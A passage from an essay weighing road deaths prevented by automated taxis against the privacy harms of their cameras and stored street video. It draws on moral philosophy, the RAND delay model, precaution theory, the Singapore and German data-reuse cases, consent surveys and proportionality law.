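With an exception for catastrophe, the answer depends on where the threshold lies and which deaths count toward it. A million deaths a year is a catastrophe by most standards, but the deaths happen one or a few at a time, and no single data rule would prevent more than a small share of them. If the threshold were 10,000 deaths a year, a fleet that halved American road deaths could use live cameras but could not store street video that prevented only 183 deaths.

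However, street filming probably does not violate the kind of right Nozick had in mind. He was mainly concerned with rights over one's body and property, and a camera on a public road takes neither. Driving near strangers also risks their lives, which seems more serious than filming them, so a constraint strict enough to forbid the cameras might forbid human driving too.

Scanlon's recent work gives privacy a more flexible kind of protection. He argues that people want not only freedom from particular intrusions but also justified confidence that others accept limits on watching them. Adding up the results of each intrusion leaves out this confidence, and the same problem arises with promises. People may break a promise when someone is in serious need, but if they could break one whenever doing so did slightly more good, nobody could rely on promises. The same reasoning would allow cameras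 that a car needs to avoid killing people, but not every recording with some small safety benefit.

Scanlon adds that privacy depends on conventions, which can differ between societies, and that breaking a reasonable one is wrong even if it does no other harm. Few conventions yet cover what a taxi company may do with video of the street. When people need a norm and none exists, he thinks part of the wrong is failing to help establish one, so a company that opposed all limits on the use of its footage could be at fault even before any law imposed them.

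### Where the theories put lives first

The table applies each view to two decisions. The first is whether to allow live cameras on an automated fleet that halves American road deaths. The second is whether to let the company keep unblurred street video for a year, on the generous assumption that keeping it accounts for 1% of the reduction in deaths.

| View | Live cameras | Stored video | What the answer assumes |
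|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation (Norcross) | Probably lives first | Open | The privacy losses add up to less than the deaths |
| Strongest claim, ex post | Lives first | Lives first | The video leads to fewer deaths than it prevents |
| Numbers don't count (Taurek) | Lives first | Lives first | Each person on camera loses little |
| Only close claims count (Voorhoeve) | Lives first | Probably lives first | Grave privacy harms are rare |
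| Strongest claim, ex ante (Frick) | Probably lives first | Open | No identifiable person faces a much larger risk |
| Rights as constraints (Nozick) | Lives first | Lives first only if filming violates no right | If filming does violate a right, the exception for catastrophe covers the cameras |

The views that most firmly put lives first do so by not adding up small losses, so an advocate who relies on them cannot add up small gains either. On these views, the hours that Hoffman expects passengers to get back cannot help outweigh a grave privacy harm, just as the viewers' enjoyment of the match cannot outweigh Jones's pain. Anyone who counts those hours has to count the pedestrians' small losses as well.

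## How should present deaths be weighed against possible future abuse?

Both sides of this comparison include present facts and forecasts. About 100 Americans die on the roads every day, but the number of lives automated driving would save in 2040 is a forecast. Cameras also film pedestrians every day, and some misuse has already happened, as when Tesla employees shared customers' videos. Only the worst misuse, such as a government tracking its opponents, is still a forecast. An advocate of automated driving who contrasts present deaths with hypothetical abuse of street video is therefore comparing the certain part of one side with the uncertain part of the other. Thierer and Hagemann's rule, that governments should hold back a new technology only for a serious and immediate threat, relies on the same contrast.

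Waymo's record over 271.3 million miles supports the safety forecast, at least for injuries on city streets, but there is no comparable evidence for estimating how often someone will abuse a fleet's recordings.

### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (RAND, 2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate how many deaths delaying automated cars would cause. They compared allowing sales of automated cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. Their model covered how fast people switch to the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much extra driving follows, and whether human-driven cars become safer too. They ran it for 500 possible futures, and an early start saved more lives in the long run in all of them, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

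| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at the start | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this example, waiting 20 years leads to 520,000 more deaths, an average of 26,000 for each year of delay. A new fleet saves few people in its first year, but if a pause moves the whole path back by a year, the total number of lives saved by 2070 falls by the number saved in the last year, when the cars do most of the driving. If they drive 80% of all miles and are 90% safer, they prevent 72% of deaths, or about 27,000 a year at the 2016 toll of just over 37,000. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo might prevent about two deaths a year, so nearly all the extra deaths from a pause today would come decades later, and only if the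 industry never caught up. In RAND's late start, the industry partly catches up because people switch faster to cars that are already very safe.

Kalra and Groves assumed that automated cars improve mainly by driving more miles, and thought it implausible that the cars could improve quickly without widespread use. Waymo has since cut injury crashes sharply while doing only a tiny share of the country's driving. Even so, waiting to deploy the cars does not save more lives in Kalra and Groves's model; at best, it saves about as many. But Waymo's record weakens the argument that a company needs an enormous fleet, and all the footage from its cameras, to make its cars safe.

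RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and says he had no influence on the report. Kalra does not recommend the earliest possible start. She warns that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life, so the right time to start is probably when the cars are somewhere between slightly safer than the average driver and nearly perfect. The report also concerns waiting for safer cars, so its figures count against a privacy rule only if the rule keeps automated cars off the road.

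Before that report appeared, the transport researcher Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, had answered the claim that the overall benefits of automated driving settle the ethical questions. He called this perhaps the strongest argument against research into how cars should distribute the risk of a crash, because anything that delays the cars harms the people who die in the meantime. He defended the research with three replies. First, fewer deaths overall may come at the expense of one group, such as cyclists. Second, societies do not simply minimise deaths, since they fear a nuclear accident far more than traffic, and a company that ignores such attitudes will lose the public's trust. Third, the safety benefits were still speculative.

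Waymo's record has weakened two of these replies, because its cars are also in far fewer injury crashes with cyclists, and the reduction in injuries is no longer speculative. For deaths, Goodall calculated that 99% confidence would require 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash, and Waymo has driven about 437 million with two or three fatal crashes. The reply about trust applies directly to privacy. People who do not trust a company with their recordings may refuse to ride in its cars or vote to keep them out, and the forecast of lives saved depends on people using the cars.

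### Steps that are hard to reverse

Arrow and Fisher (1974) gave the classic argument for caution in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Someone deciding whether to dam a valley can build the dam later but cannot easily undo it. If better information may arrive in the meantime, waiting has extra value because the decision-maker can use that information. Economists call this the quasi-option value.

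Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the argument with two periods. Their version fits a robotaxi company that wants to share its unblurred street video with many other firms, because nobody can reliably get the copies back. Sharing brings a benefit B in the first period. In the second, it brings either a further gain G, with probability p, or a loss L if someone abuses the video. A company that waits gives up B, but it can learn which outcome to expect before deciding whether to share.

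share now = B + pG − (1 − p)L

wait and learn = pG

So waiting is better when (1 − p)L is greater than B. Suppose B is 2, G is 5, L is 15 and the chance of a good outcome is 80%. Sharing now is worth 2 + 4 − 3 = 3. Deciding later without learning anything is worth 4 − 3 = 1, so a regulator who ignored the chance to learn would share now. But waiting and learning is worth 4, so waiting is better. The quasi-option value is 4 − 1 = 3. If B were 4 instead, sharing now would be worth 5, and the company should share even though the step is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher thought irreversibility reduces the benefits of a step but does not rule it out.

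Deaths are irreversible too, and the formula includes the deaths that waiting would cause, because B covers every life saved in the first period. For a large fleet, B could be thousands of lives a year. The cars are also fairly easy to withdraw, as California showed in 2023 when it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. For sharing unblurred video, B is probably small and the harm is hard to undo, so the argument supports holding back the recordings much more than holding back the cars.

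Whether to go ahead or wait also depends on how the missing information can be obtained. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for going ahead is stronger if only going ahead can produce the information. An oil company, for example, has to drill some wells to find out what is there, whereas a biologist can study the plants in a valley without damming it. Learning how safely automated cars drive is more like drilling, because it requires driving them on real streets. Much of what we need to know about privacy can be learned without deploying the cars. De Montjoye's team, for example, used existing phone records to measure how easily location trails identify people. But some risks, such as how police would use a fleet's archive, may become clear only once the archive exists. Fisher and Hanemann add that the first small step may yield most of the information, in which case a limited trial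 would be enough.

### Precaution on both sides

Arrow and Fisher's method needs probabilities, and nobody has a good estimate of the probability that a future government will misuse street video. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases, but its versions differ greatly. In 1998 a group of scientists, officials and activists wrote the Wingspread Statement, which calls for precautionary measures against a threat to health or the environment even when science has not fully established cause and effect.

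The philosopher Gardiner (2004), writing about climate change, defends a narrower version of the precautionary principle based on John Rawls's maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner thinks the rule is reasonable when the people deciding lack reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and face some possible outcomes that are unacceptable. Most writers on precaution add that the danger must be realistic, because people can imagine almost anything leading to catastrophe.

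It would be unacceptable for a government to use a national archive of street video to hunt its opponents, and the probability of this is unknown. Whether the principle applies therefore depends mostly on how much people care about the gains. Most people care about preventing 18,000 deaths a year, so the principle does not apply to automated driving as a whole. It does apply to using riders' data for advertising, which adds nothing to safety. Keeping unblurred video for a year is an intermediate case. Even if that saved 183 lives a year, the gain could count as small only in comparison with a catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner's later work, argues that no single rule can capture what precaution requires.

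In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) argues that the stronger versions of the principle lead "in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who follows the Wingspread Statement would have to stop robotaxis until companies proved that nobody would misuse their footage. But stopping them also threatens health, because people die in crashes that the cars would have avoided.

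Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, and they worry more about unfamiliar dangers than familiar ones. Both habits work against automated driving. Being filmed by an automated car feels like a loss, while nobody notices the missed gain when such a car would have saved a life. The cars are also new, whereas people have lived with road deaths for more than a century.

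His objection is much weaker against Gardiner's version. Where delay would lead to many deaths, the condition about small gains is not met, so that version does not apply and cannot require contradictory actions.

### Function creep in Singapore and Germany

We can judge whether the danger is realistic by looking at what happened to other archives. Function creep, as in General Motors' sale of driving records, happens because data are expensive to collect but cost very little to reuse. The first proposal for a new use also tends to involve a serious crime, which makes it hard to refuse.

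In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app and later a wearable token that recorded which people had been near each other, so that officials could trace Covid-19 infections. Giam, a member of parliament, said in the speech *TraceTogether and police investigations* that for more than nine months the privacy statement promised the data would be used "solely" for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 the minister of state Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, told parliament that police could obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether data. Giam says the government changed the privacy statement that afternoon.

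The police had held this power all along, so the promise was wrong from the start. Four days later the government acknowledged its error in the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) and promised a law to restrict police use of the data. Parliament passed it in February after a public outcry, according to *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good* (Siew, 2021). The law limits police use of the data to investigating seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. By then more than 80% of the population had the app or the token, according to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). In that notice, the government also promised that public agencies would delete the personal data after the pandemic.

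The police had asked for the data only once. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, told parliament that the request concerned a murder and produced nothing useful, because the suspect's phone did not have the app. Several members still wanted to extend police access to less serious offences, such as molestation. Tan agreed that the data would help to solve these crimes but did not extend access to them.

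Germany took the opposite approach. Its motorway toll system for lorries records routes, times and number plates and photographs vehicles, and the original law reserved these data for the toll system. According to *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), a local court read this restriction narrowly in 2003 and ordered the seizure of toll data to investigate the theft of a container lorry. The federal data protection commissioner asked parliament for a clarification, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence to the law that forbids anyone to transfer, use or seize the data under any other law.

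The demand returned in 2005, when prosecutors could not use toll data against a lorry driver who had killed someone with his vehicle, and the press criticised the ban. The research service saw no sign that the data were the only way to solve that case and considered the ban constitutional. But it suspected that a total ban might be open to challenge if toll data were the only means of solving a murder, and suggested parliament consider exceptions. An interior minister later announced a bill to lift the restriction, according to *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*, a protest by the civil-liberties group Humanistische Union. In 2017 the justice ministers of the German states argued about it again, and the FDP, a liberal party, called the proposal a breach of the promise made when the toll began (*Mautdaten*, 2017).

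The ban on police access remains in place despite all this. Toll Collect's *Data protection*, a page by the toll operator, says investigators cannot obtain the data for any purpose. The latest change to the toll law, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), gives toll inspectors more data but does not mention the police. Other uses of the data have grown, though. A bill in the German parliament proposed allowing the use of toll data with identities replaced by codes.

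These cases make it realistic to expect police to ask for any large archive of people's movements, but we can't use them to estimate how likely abuse is. Both are well known because people fought over them, and nobody has counted the archives that caused no dispute. Both also involved police investigating serious crimes, which many people would welcome, rather than persecuting opponents.

Singapore and Germany offer some evidence about how well privacy protections hold. Singapore's privacy statement gave no protection against a police power that already existed. Germany's statute has held for more than 20 years, apparently because parliament explicitly forbade seizure under other laws. Waymo's insistence on warrants is closer to Singapore's statement, since it is the company's own practice and its privacy policy allows broader disclosure.

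### A decision table

If nobody knows the probability of abuse, we can still check how much the decision depends on it. A fleet that halved American road deaths would save 18,320 lives a year. In a benign future, nobody seriously abuses its recordings. In an abusive future, the harm each year is as bad as 10,000 deaths if the company keeps and shares data freely, or 1,000 deaths under strict limits such as blurring, quick deletion and a warrant requirement. These harm figures are invented, and they assume that people can compare such harms with deaths. The table gives the lives saved in one year, minus the harm from abuse.

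| Option | Benign future | Abusive future |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy freely | 18,320 | 8,320 |
| Deploy with data limits that cost 1% of the safety gain | 18,137 | 17,137 |
| Deploy with data limits that cost no safety | 18,320 | 17,320 |
| Delay for a year | 0 | 0 |

Data limits that don't reduce safety are the best choice however likely future abuse is. They do as well as unrestricted deployment if the data is never abused and much better if it is, and they beat delay in both cases. A ban on using riders' data for advertising is probably one such limit.

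If the limits cost 183 lives a year, the choice depends on the probability of abuse. Free deployment is better by 183 in the benign future and worse by 8,817 in the abusive one, so the two options break even when the chance of abuse is 183 ÷ 9,000, or about 2%. If free deployment caused a tenth as much harm, equal to 1,000 deaths, the limits would be worthwhile only if the chance of abuse were above about 20%. If the harm were below about 200 deaths, free deployment would be better even if abuse were certain.

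In this table, the worst result of deploying with limits is better than the best result of delay, so delay is never the best option, even if putting cameras on the road makes an abusive future more likely. Delay would be better only if the harm that remained under the limits were worse than 18,137 deaths a year. If the limits prevent nine-tenths of the harm, deployment without limits would have to cause harm as bad as 181,000 deaths a year, about five times the number of people killed on American roads. A violent dictatorship could do that much damage, but street video would account for only part of it.

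The argument is weak where it assumes that limits would still work in an abusive future, since a government that wanted to persecute people could repeal them. Deleting video would protect people better after a repeal than restricting access to it, because a later government cannot seize video that no longer exists. It could only order companies to keep recordings from then on.

The case for delay also seems stronger when the fleet is small. If one leak of trip records helped stalkers kill two people, those deaths would offset the lives that Waymo's cars might save in a year. The case against delay then depends on the much larger number of lives the cars may save later, which is the uncertain part of the safety argument. Starting with strict privacy limits keeps more options open than delaying or starting without them, since a legislature can relax the limits if fears of abuse prove unfounded.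 However, engineers can't recover video the company has already deleted.

### Named victims and statistics

People's reactions to victims also affect these decisions. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic let people donate some of the five dollars they had just earned to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl called Rokia gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect. However, a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found only a small average effect, and when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with more people in 2023, they found none.

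If the effect is real, it works against automated driving, because nobody can name the people the cars will save. Someone who avoids a crash in 2030 because an automated car braked in time will never know it. The pedestrian whom a Cruise car dragged in 2023 was one particular person, and that crash drew far more attention than most of that year's road deaths. Advocates try to make up for this with stories. RAND's article about its 500 scenarios, for example, includes the collision that Kalra survived at 19.

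Most losses of privacy have no named victim either, so limits on data are harder to defend when the police want recordings of a particular crime. In Germany, one demand for toll data followed the murder of an 18-year-old schoolgirl, according to Humanistische Union's *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*. The drivers whose movements the law protected were anonymous. Legislators can reduce this pressure by setting the limits before such a case arises. The German parliament closed a loophole in its toll data law in 2004, when the case at issue was only the theft of a lorry.

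## Who bears the privacy loss, and did they agree to it?

Suppose automated cars arrive in a town of 1,000 people, and the extra safety is worth $800 a year to each of them. For 990 people, the cars' cameras are a nuisance that costs each of them $100 a year. The other ten are hiding from a violent relative or could face deportation, and the cameras cost each of them $20,000 a year in danger and precautions. The town gains $800,000 a year and loses $299,000, so a cost-benefit analysis favours the cars. But each of the ten is $19,200 a year worse off, while everyone else is $700 better off.

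Economists often reply that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, which they call the Kaldor-Hicks test. Here the winners gain $693,000 in total and could easily cover the losers' $192,000. But the test doesn't require them to pay, and payment would be hard to arrange. The company doesn't know who the ten are, and they could claim the money only by telling someone why they fear cameras. Deleting the video would protect them without identifying them.

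Dakota Digital Academy's *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* lists five factors that engineers use to decide whether a risk is morally acceptable: whether people understand it, whether they accept it voluntarily, whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, whether a safer alternative exists, and whether the risks and advantages are fairly shared. Showing that the total benefits exceed the total drawbacks addresses only the third factor.

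### What each group gains and loses

| Group | Gain | Privacy loss | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | Safer trips and free time on the way | Trip history, cabin video and account details | Yes, while they have another way to travel |
| People on the street | A lower risk of injury | Video of where they were and when | Only by avoiding streets where the cars run |
| People hiding from police, immigration officers or an abuser | The same lower risk | The same video, with far worse consequences if it exposes them | Only by avoiding those streets |
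| Operating companies | Fares, and footage for improving their software | Almost none | They set the terms |
| People in poorer countries | Almost none so far | Almost none so far | Few such cars run there |

Bystanders gain safety from automated driving as well as losing privacy. Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers are, and pedestrians get that protection without buying a ride. Most of them probably gain more than they lose. People with the most to fear from being recorded get the same protection, but the same few seconds of video could harm them far more. Police can obtain footage with a warrant, and someone without legal immigration status may avoid a street where robotaxis wait even if no officer ever asks for the recordings. On Frick's view, the claim of these more vulnerable people could therefore come before everyone else's small gain in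 safety.

Companies have the most control over the size of the privacy loss but bear little of it. A company that keeps street video for an extra year gets all the commercial benefit, while the people in the video bear most of the risk. It will therefore tend to keep more video than if the risk were its own. Fines and lawsuits can correct this, but only if someone discovers the misuse.

People in poorer countries, where most road deaths occur, have a different complaint, which is that robotaxis in San Francisco do nothing to prevent those deaths. Footage from San Francisco may eventually improve cars that save lives in Lagos or Dhaka. If it does, Californian pedestrians will have given up some privacy to help strangers abroad, and many of those pedestrians might think that worthwhile. But until a company offers the software in those cities at a price residents can afford, road deaths there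 can't justify filming anyone.

Americans already worry that the gains from driverless cars will be shared unfairly, though their concerns are mostly about money. In a late-2021 survey of 4,631 adults, analysed by researchers at the University of California San Diego, most feared job losses from driverless cars and many expected income inequality to get worse (HealthDay, 2026).

### Consent inside and outside the car

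A robotaxi rider accepts the company's terms before the trip, but this consent is limited. Even a rider who reads all of Waymo's privacy policy won't learn how long the company keeps cabin video. Riders also can't easily consent to uses the company hasn't yet thought of, such as training a future product.

The rider's consent also means less when refusing is difficult. Today a person who dislikes cabin cameras can drive, take a bus or find a taxi without them. But in YouGov's *Transportation* (2026), a poll of 2,149 American citizens, 27% rated their local public transport poor or terrible, and 52% said it was difficult to reach the places they needed on foot. If robotaxis became cheap enough to drive ordinary taxis out of business, people who cannot drive and live where public transport is poor and walking is difficult would have to accept the cameras or stay at home.

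Bystanders do not agree to any terms before a car's cameras record them. A company could put a notice on the car, but by the time a pedestrian reads it, the cameras have already recorded them. Using the pavement does not count as agreement either, since people need it to get to work.

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held that drivers must always be able to decide whether their vehicle data are passed on and used, according to a summary by the Australian research centre iMOVE. That rule would suit a privately owned car, but a robotaxi has no driver to decide, and with either car the pedestrians it films would have no say.

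### How drivers explain the loss away

Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, tried to find out why some people say they don't mind being recorded. They interviewed 16 Americans for 45 to 90 minutes each. All had used cars with automated features at least three times a week for six months. Twelve drove Teslas, two Polestars, one a Chevrolet and one a Mitsubishi. These cars have only driver assistance.

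Only three of the 16 raised specific privacy concerns about their cars, and even these were mostly vague. The exception was a privacy researcher, who worried more about other people than about herself. She objected that Tesla's Sentry Mode, which guards a parked car, stores images of anyone who comes near it, and she thought few people understood this.

The other drivers gave reasons for not worrying. In 14 interviews drivers said they trusted the manufacturer, and in ten they saw data collection as necessary for better software. Most also compared the car with phones and websites that already track them. One driver pointed out that he could switch off location sharing on his phone but not in his car, and still didn't mind.

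Several drivers justified the cabin camera, which films them, by citing the cameras that watch the road. The cabin camera may help keep a driver attentive, but the car doesn't need it to detect cyclists. Some also felt they had no choice, because Tesla required anyone who wanted the test version of its most advanced driving software to accept cabin monitoring. One driver called this condition "non-negotiable".

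Perry and Ammari interpret the drivers' attitude as "digital resignation", in which people want to control their information but have concluded that they can't. If they are right, the drivers' calm is weak evidence of consent. But Perry and Ammari accept that some drivers may have judged the software worth the data. A study could separate the two explanations by offering drivers the same features without the data collection, at no extra cost, and counting how many switched.

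The study cannot show how common either attitude is, because its 16 participants were volunteers who regularly used cars with these features. The sample therefore left out people who had refused such a car on privacy grounds. Perry and Ammari note that interviews can understate privacy concerns, because people think of more specific worries when researchers describe concrete scenarios. Only one participant managed to obtain her own driving records. She was surprised to find second-by-second speeds and the times when doors had opened, but she still struggled to say how the records could harm her. The study included no robotaxi passengers or pedestrians, so it provides no evidence on whether bystanders accept being filmed.

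### What the polls measure

Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports a much larger Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February 2026. It found that 71% would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be not at all comfortable. Another 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% extremely or very comfortable.

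Among respondents who had already taken a driverless ride, 40% chose one of the two most comfortable answers. Only 5% of the others did. Riding may reassure people, or people who already trust the cars may be more likely to try them. A single survey can't separate these explanations, and only about 250 respondents, 5% of the sample, had ridden in a driverless car.

The survey is also a poor guide to people's views on privacy. It asked, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" (Pew Research Center, 2026). Someone who feared a crash and someone who disliked the cameras would have given the same answer. A pedestrian who would happily ride in a robotaxi but objects to its cameras on the street would have counted as comfortable.

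In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May poll of 1,112 American citizens, 26% chose more privacy as an advantage of a driverless taxi over one with a driver. 15% chose less privacy as a disadvantage, and 59% chose technical malfunctions. Many people apparently think of privacy in a taxi as not having a driver who can listen. They may not know about the cabin cameras, or may mind a stranger in the front seat more than a recording. Both questions were about passengers, so the poll can't show what bystanders think.

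### Making automated driving compulsory

Riders could lose the choice they now have if governments banned human driving. The law professor Michael Dorf made an early case for an eventual ban in the legal magazine Verdict (2016), comparing it to the requirement that cars have turn signals. Regulators accepted hand signals only until something safer became normal.

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers, and that human driving should become illegal once driverless cars are safer for other people. They reason that people may risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who have not agreed to it. On their view, someone who insists on driving when a safer machine is available would be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot".

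They think governments would be more likely to require new cars to drive themselves, with no manual option, than to ban human driving overnight, because most people would still own older cars. Lawsuits could push in the same direction if a victim argued that a driver was negligent to take over from a safer system. Insurers would also charge more to cover human drivers.

Sparrow and Howard recognise that automated cars could divide risk unfairly. A small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths, so a car could be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers. Putting everyone in such cars would endanger careful drivers for the benefit of others. They reply that engineers should soon be able to make the cars safer than even the best driver, so the problem won't last. That reply doesn't apply to privacy, because better software also makes an archive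 of street video easier to search.

Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, set out the argument more carefully. They assume four conditions:

1. Automated cars are as readily available as ordinary ones.
2. They cost about the same.
3. They are about as effective and reliable for the purposes people use cars for.
4. They impose less risk of death and injury on others.

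If these hold, they argue, driving an ordinary car is wrong for the same reason as drunk driving. It imposes a significantly higher risk on other people when the driver could reach the same goal more safely with little extra burden. Giving up the pleasure of driving is too small a sacrifice to change this, and enthusiasts could still drive on private roads and racetracks.

Bhargava and Berkey then compare a ban on selling new ordinary cars with compulsory vaccination. In both cases, one person's refusal endangers others, and the benefit per person grows as more people take part. They also cite the early American projections, in which each percentage point of automated cars saves about 110 lives a year when such cars are 10% of all cars, 192 at 50% and 241 at 90%, partly because cars that communicate with each other can coordinate.

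Bhargava and Berkey think the case for compulsory automated driving is stronger than the case for compulsory vaccination. A vaccine, unlike a rule about cars, enters the body. It also carries a small risk of side effects, which differs from the risk of the disease, whereas an automated car simply reduces the risk of a crash that people already face. But a car that records its passengers adds a different kind of risk, because their trip history could leak. In this respect automated cars resemble vaccines more than Bhargava and Berkey allow.

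Their own account of costs also leaves room for the privacy objection. They count anything that sets back a person's interests as a cost, and they mention lack of privacy as one reason why people need not take public transport even though it is safer for others. If having to travel with strangers can excuse someone from taking a bus, a permanent record of their journeys might excuse them from taking a robotaxi. That cost is probably small for most people, so they would still have a duty to use the safer car. But it may be large for the woman hiding from a violent former husband. A moral duty can allow for her situation, but a ban on ordinary cars would exempt her only if she could prove it to an official.

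### If every car trip leaves a record

Sparrow and Howard expect most people to stop owning cars and buy transport by subscription, choosing a destination on a phone app. They also want governments to discourage private car ownership eventually, for the sake of the environment and cities. They don't discuss the records such a system would produce. Every car journey to a clinic, a mosque or a political meeting would be recorded in somebody's account, and a person whose account the company closed might be unable to travel by car.

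People can already be tracked in ordinary cars through number plates and phones, so travel is not fully anonymous even without a ban. But a driver today can leave their phone at home, and then no single company has a record of every trip they make.

Some people oppose compulsion itself. UnHerd (2019) reported that the Human Driving Association, which wanted a constitutional right to drive, already had 10,000 members. *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?* defends a narrower right, limited to driving off public roads because of the harm drivers do to others. That compromise, like Bhargava and Berkey's racetracks, preserves the pleasure of driving but does not help someone who wants to visit a doctor without leaving a record.

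The argument for compulsion doesn't depend on the records, however, and a government that required automated cars could also forbid them to store most of what they sense. Similarly, a state can require a vaccine without letting the manufacturer keep patients' medical histories for product development. Compulsion would strengthen the case for strict limits on data, because companies could no longer say that riders had agreed to the terms and would have to justify each recording separately.

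### Risks that nobody agreed to

A defender of robotaxis can reply that if everything that affects bystanders on the street required their consent, human driving would have to stop before robotaxis did. Pedestrians never agreed to let human drivers endanger them, as Sparrow and Howard point out, and the law tolerates more risk than it has to, as with speed limits. Replacing a human driver with an automated one also lowers a risk that pedestrians never accepted, in exchange for recording them without their consent.

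This is a good reply to anyone who would ban live cameras for lack of consent, but a much weaker defence of stored video, because pedestrians would keep nearly all the safety benefit if companies stored far less of it. Traffic risk is also largely mutual, since many pedestrians drive on other days and benefit from the same permission. But robotaxi companies film pedestrians, who have no access to the companies' archives unless the law or the company grants it.

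Another reply is that public decisions can stand in for individual consent. Residents don't each agree to a one-way street, for example, but they can vote out the council that created it. Many Americans seem to want this kind of control. In TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, a University of Texas survey, about three in four people said communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation.

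Communities might decide against driverless taxis. In YouGov's May poll, 51% opposed allowing them in their city or town and 31% supported it. Some of that opposition rests on beliefs that Waymo's injury record contradicts. Only 21% expected widespread use of driverless cars to reduce the number of people killed or injured in traffic, while 34% expected an increase. A badly informed vote has the same weakness as a rider's agreement to unread terms, so telling voters about both the crash record and the cameras would make their decision a better substitute for consent. Stricter regulation might be a compromise, since 71% wanted driverless cars to be more regulated, compared with the 51% who opposed local driverless taxis.

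Noncitizen immigrants cannot vote in most American elections, and YouGov's poll covered only citizens. Even a fair vote can be unfair to a minority that carries most of the privacy risk while the majority gains safety, so the minority needs protections that a simple majority can't easily remove.

Rules can spread the burden more fairly. If a company deletes everyone's video after a short time, the ten frightened people in the imaginary town get the protection they need, and the other 990 lose little. The company and, through fares, its riders pay for blurring and deletion, and the riders chose the service. Perry and Ammari propose limits on data collection, a right for all users to see and delete their data, and displays that tell pedestrians when a parked car is recording. The displays would inform bystanders without giving them a way to refuse, so they would work better alongside deletion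 than in place of it.

Simon argues that recording everyone is fairer than stopping particular groups on the street. This argument works best when being recorded has similar consequences for everyone, but a citizen and a person facing deportation can appear in the same video and run very different risks. A rule forbidding companies to give footage to immigration authorities without a judge's order would do more for the person facing deportation than filming everyone equally does.

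## How have courts and lawmakers weighed road safety against privacy?

Judges have decided cases about speed cameras, number-plate readers and drivers' records in which a government cited public safety to defend collecting or publishing people's data. European judges assess proportionality, meaning whether a limit on a right is suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. American judges mostly ask the narrower question of whether the police carried out a search.

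### The steps of proportionality

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), a ruling on police cameras in Bavaria, sets out the usual German version of the proportionality test. A measure must have a legitimate purpose and be suitable, meaning only that it helps to achieve that purpose. It must also be necessary, so it fails if a less intrusive measure would work equally well. Finally, the purpose must be weighty enough to justify the intrusion, which lawyers call proportionality in the strict sense.

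The necessity step corresponds to the fourth premise of the argument for putting road safety first, that nothing else would prevent the deaths equally well without the loss of privacy. The final step corresponds to the fifth premise, that the loss of privacy is less bad than the deaths. The final step is the hardest, but judges take the steps in order and often don't reach it. For example, if a buckle sensor checks seat belts just as well as a cabin camera does, filming passengers for that purpose is unnecessary, and the court doesn't have to weigh their privacy against the lives saved.

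An alternative that works slightly less well does not make a measure unnecessary. If blurring all stored video reduced the safety gain by 1%, a judge could not reject unblurred storage at the necessity step and would have to weigh the extra lives saved against the loss of privacy.

Constitutional rights mainly bind governments, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies similar reasoning to companies. A company that relies on its legitimate interests may process only the data it needs for them, and only if the interests of the people recorded do not override its own.

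### Alexy's weight formula

The legal theorist Robert Alexy tried to show that the final step can be a rational procedure. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, writes it as a fraction. With privacy on top and safety below, it reads:

W = (Iₚ × Wₚ × Rₚ) / (Iₛ × Wₛ × Rₛ)

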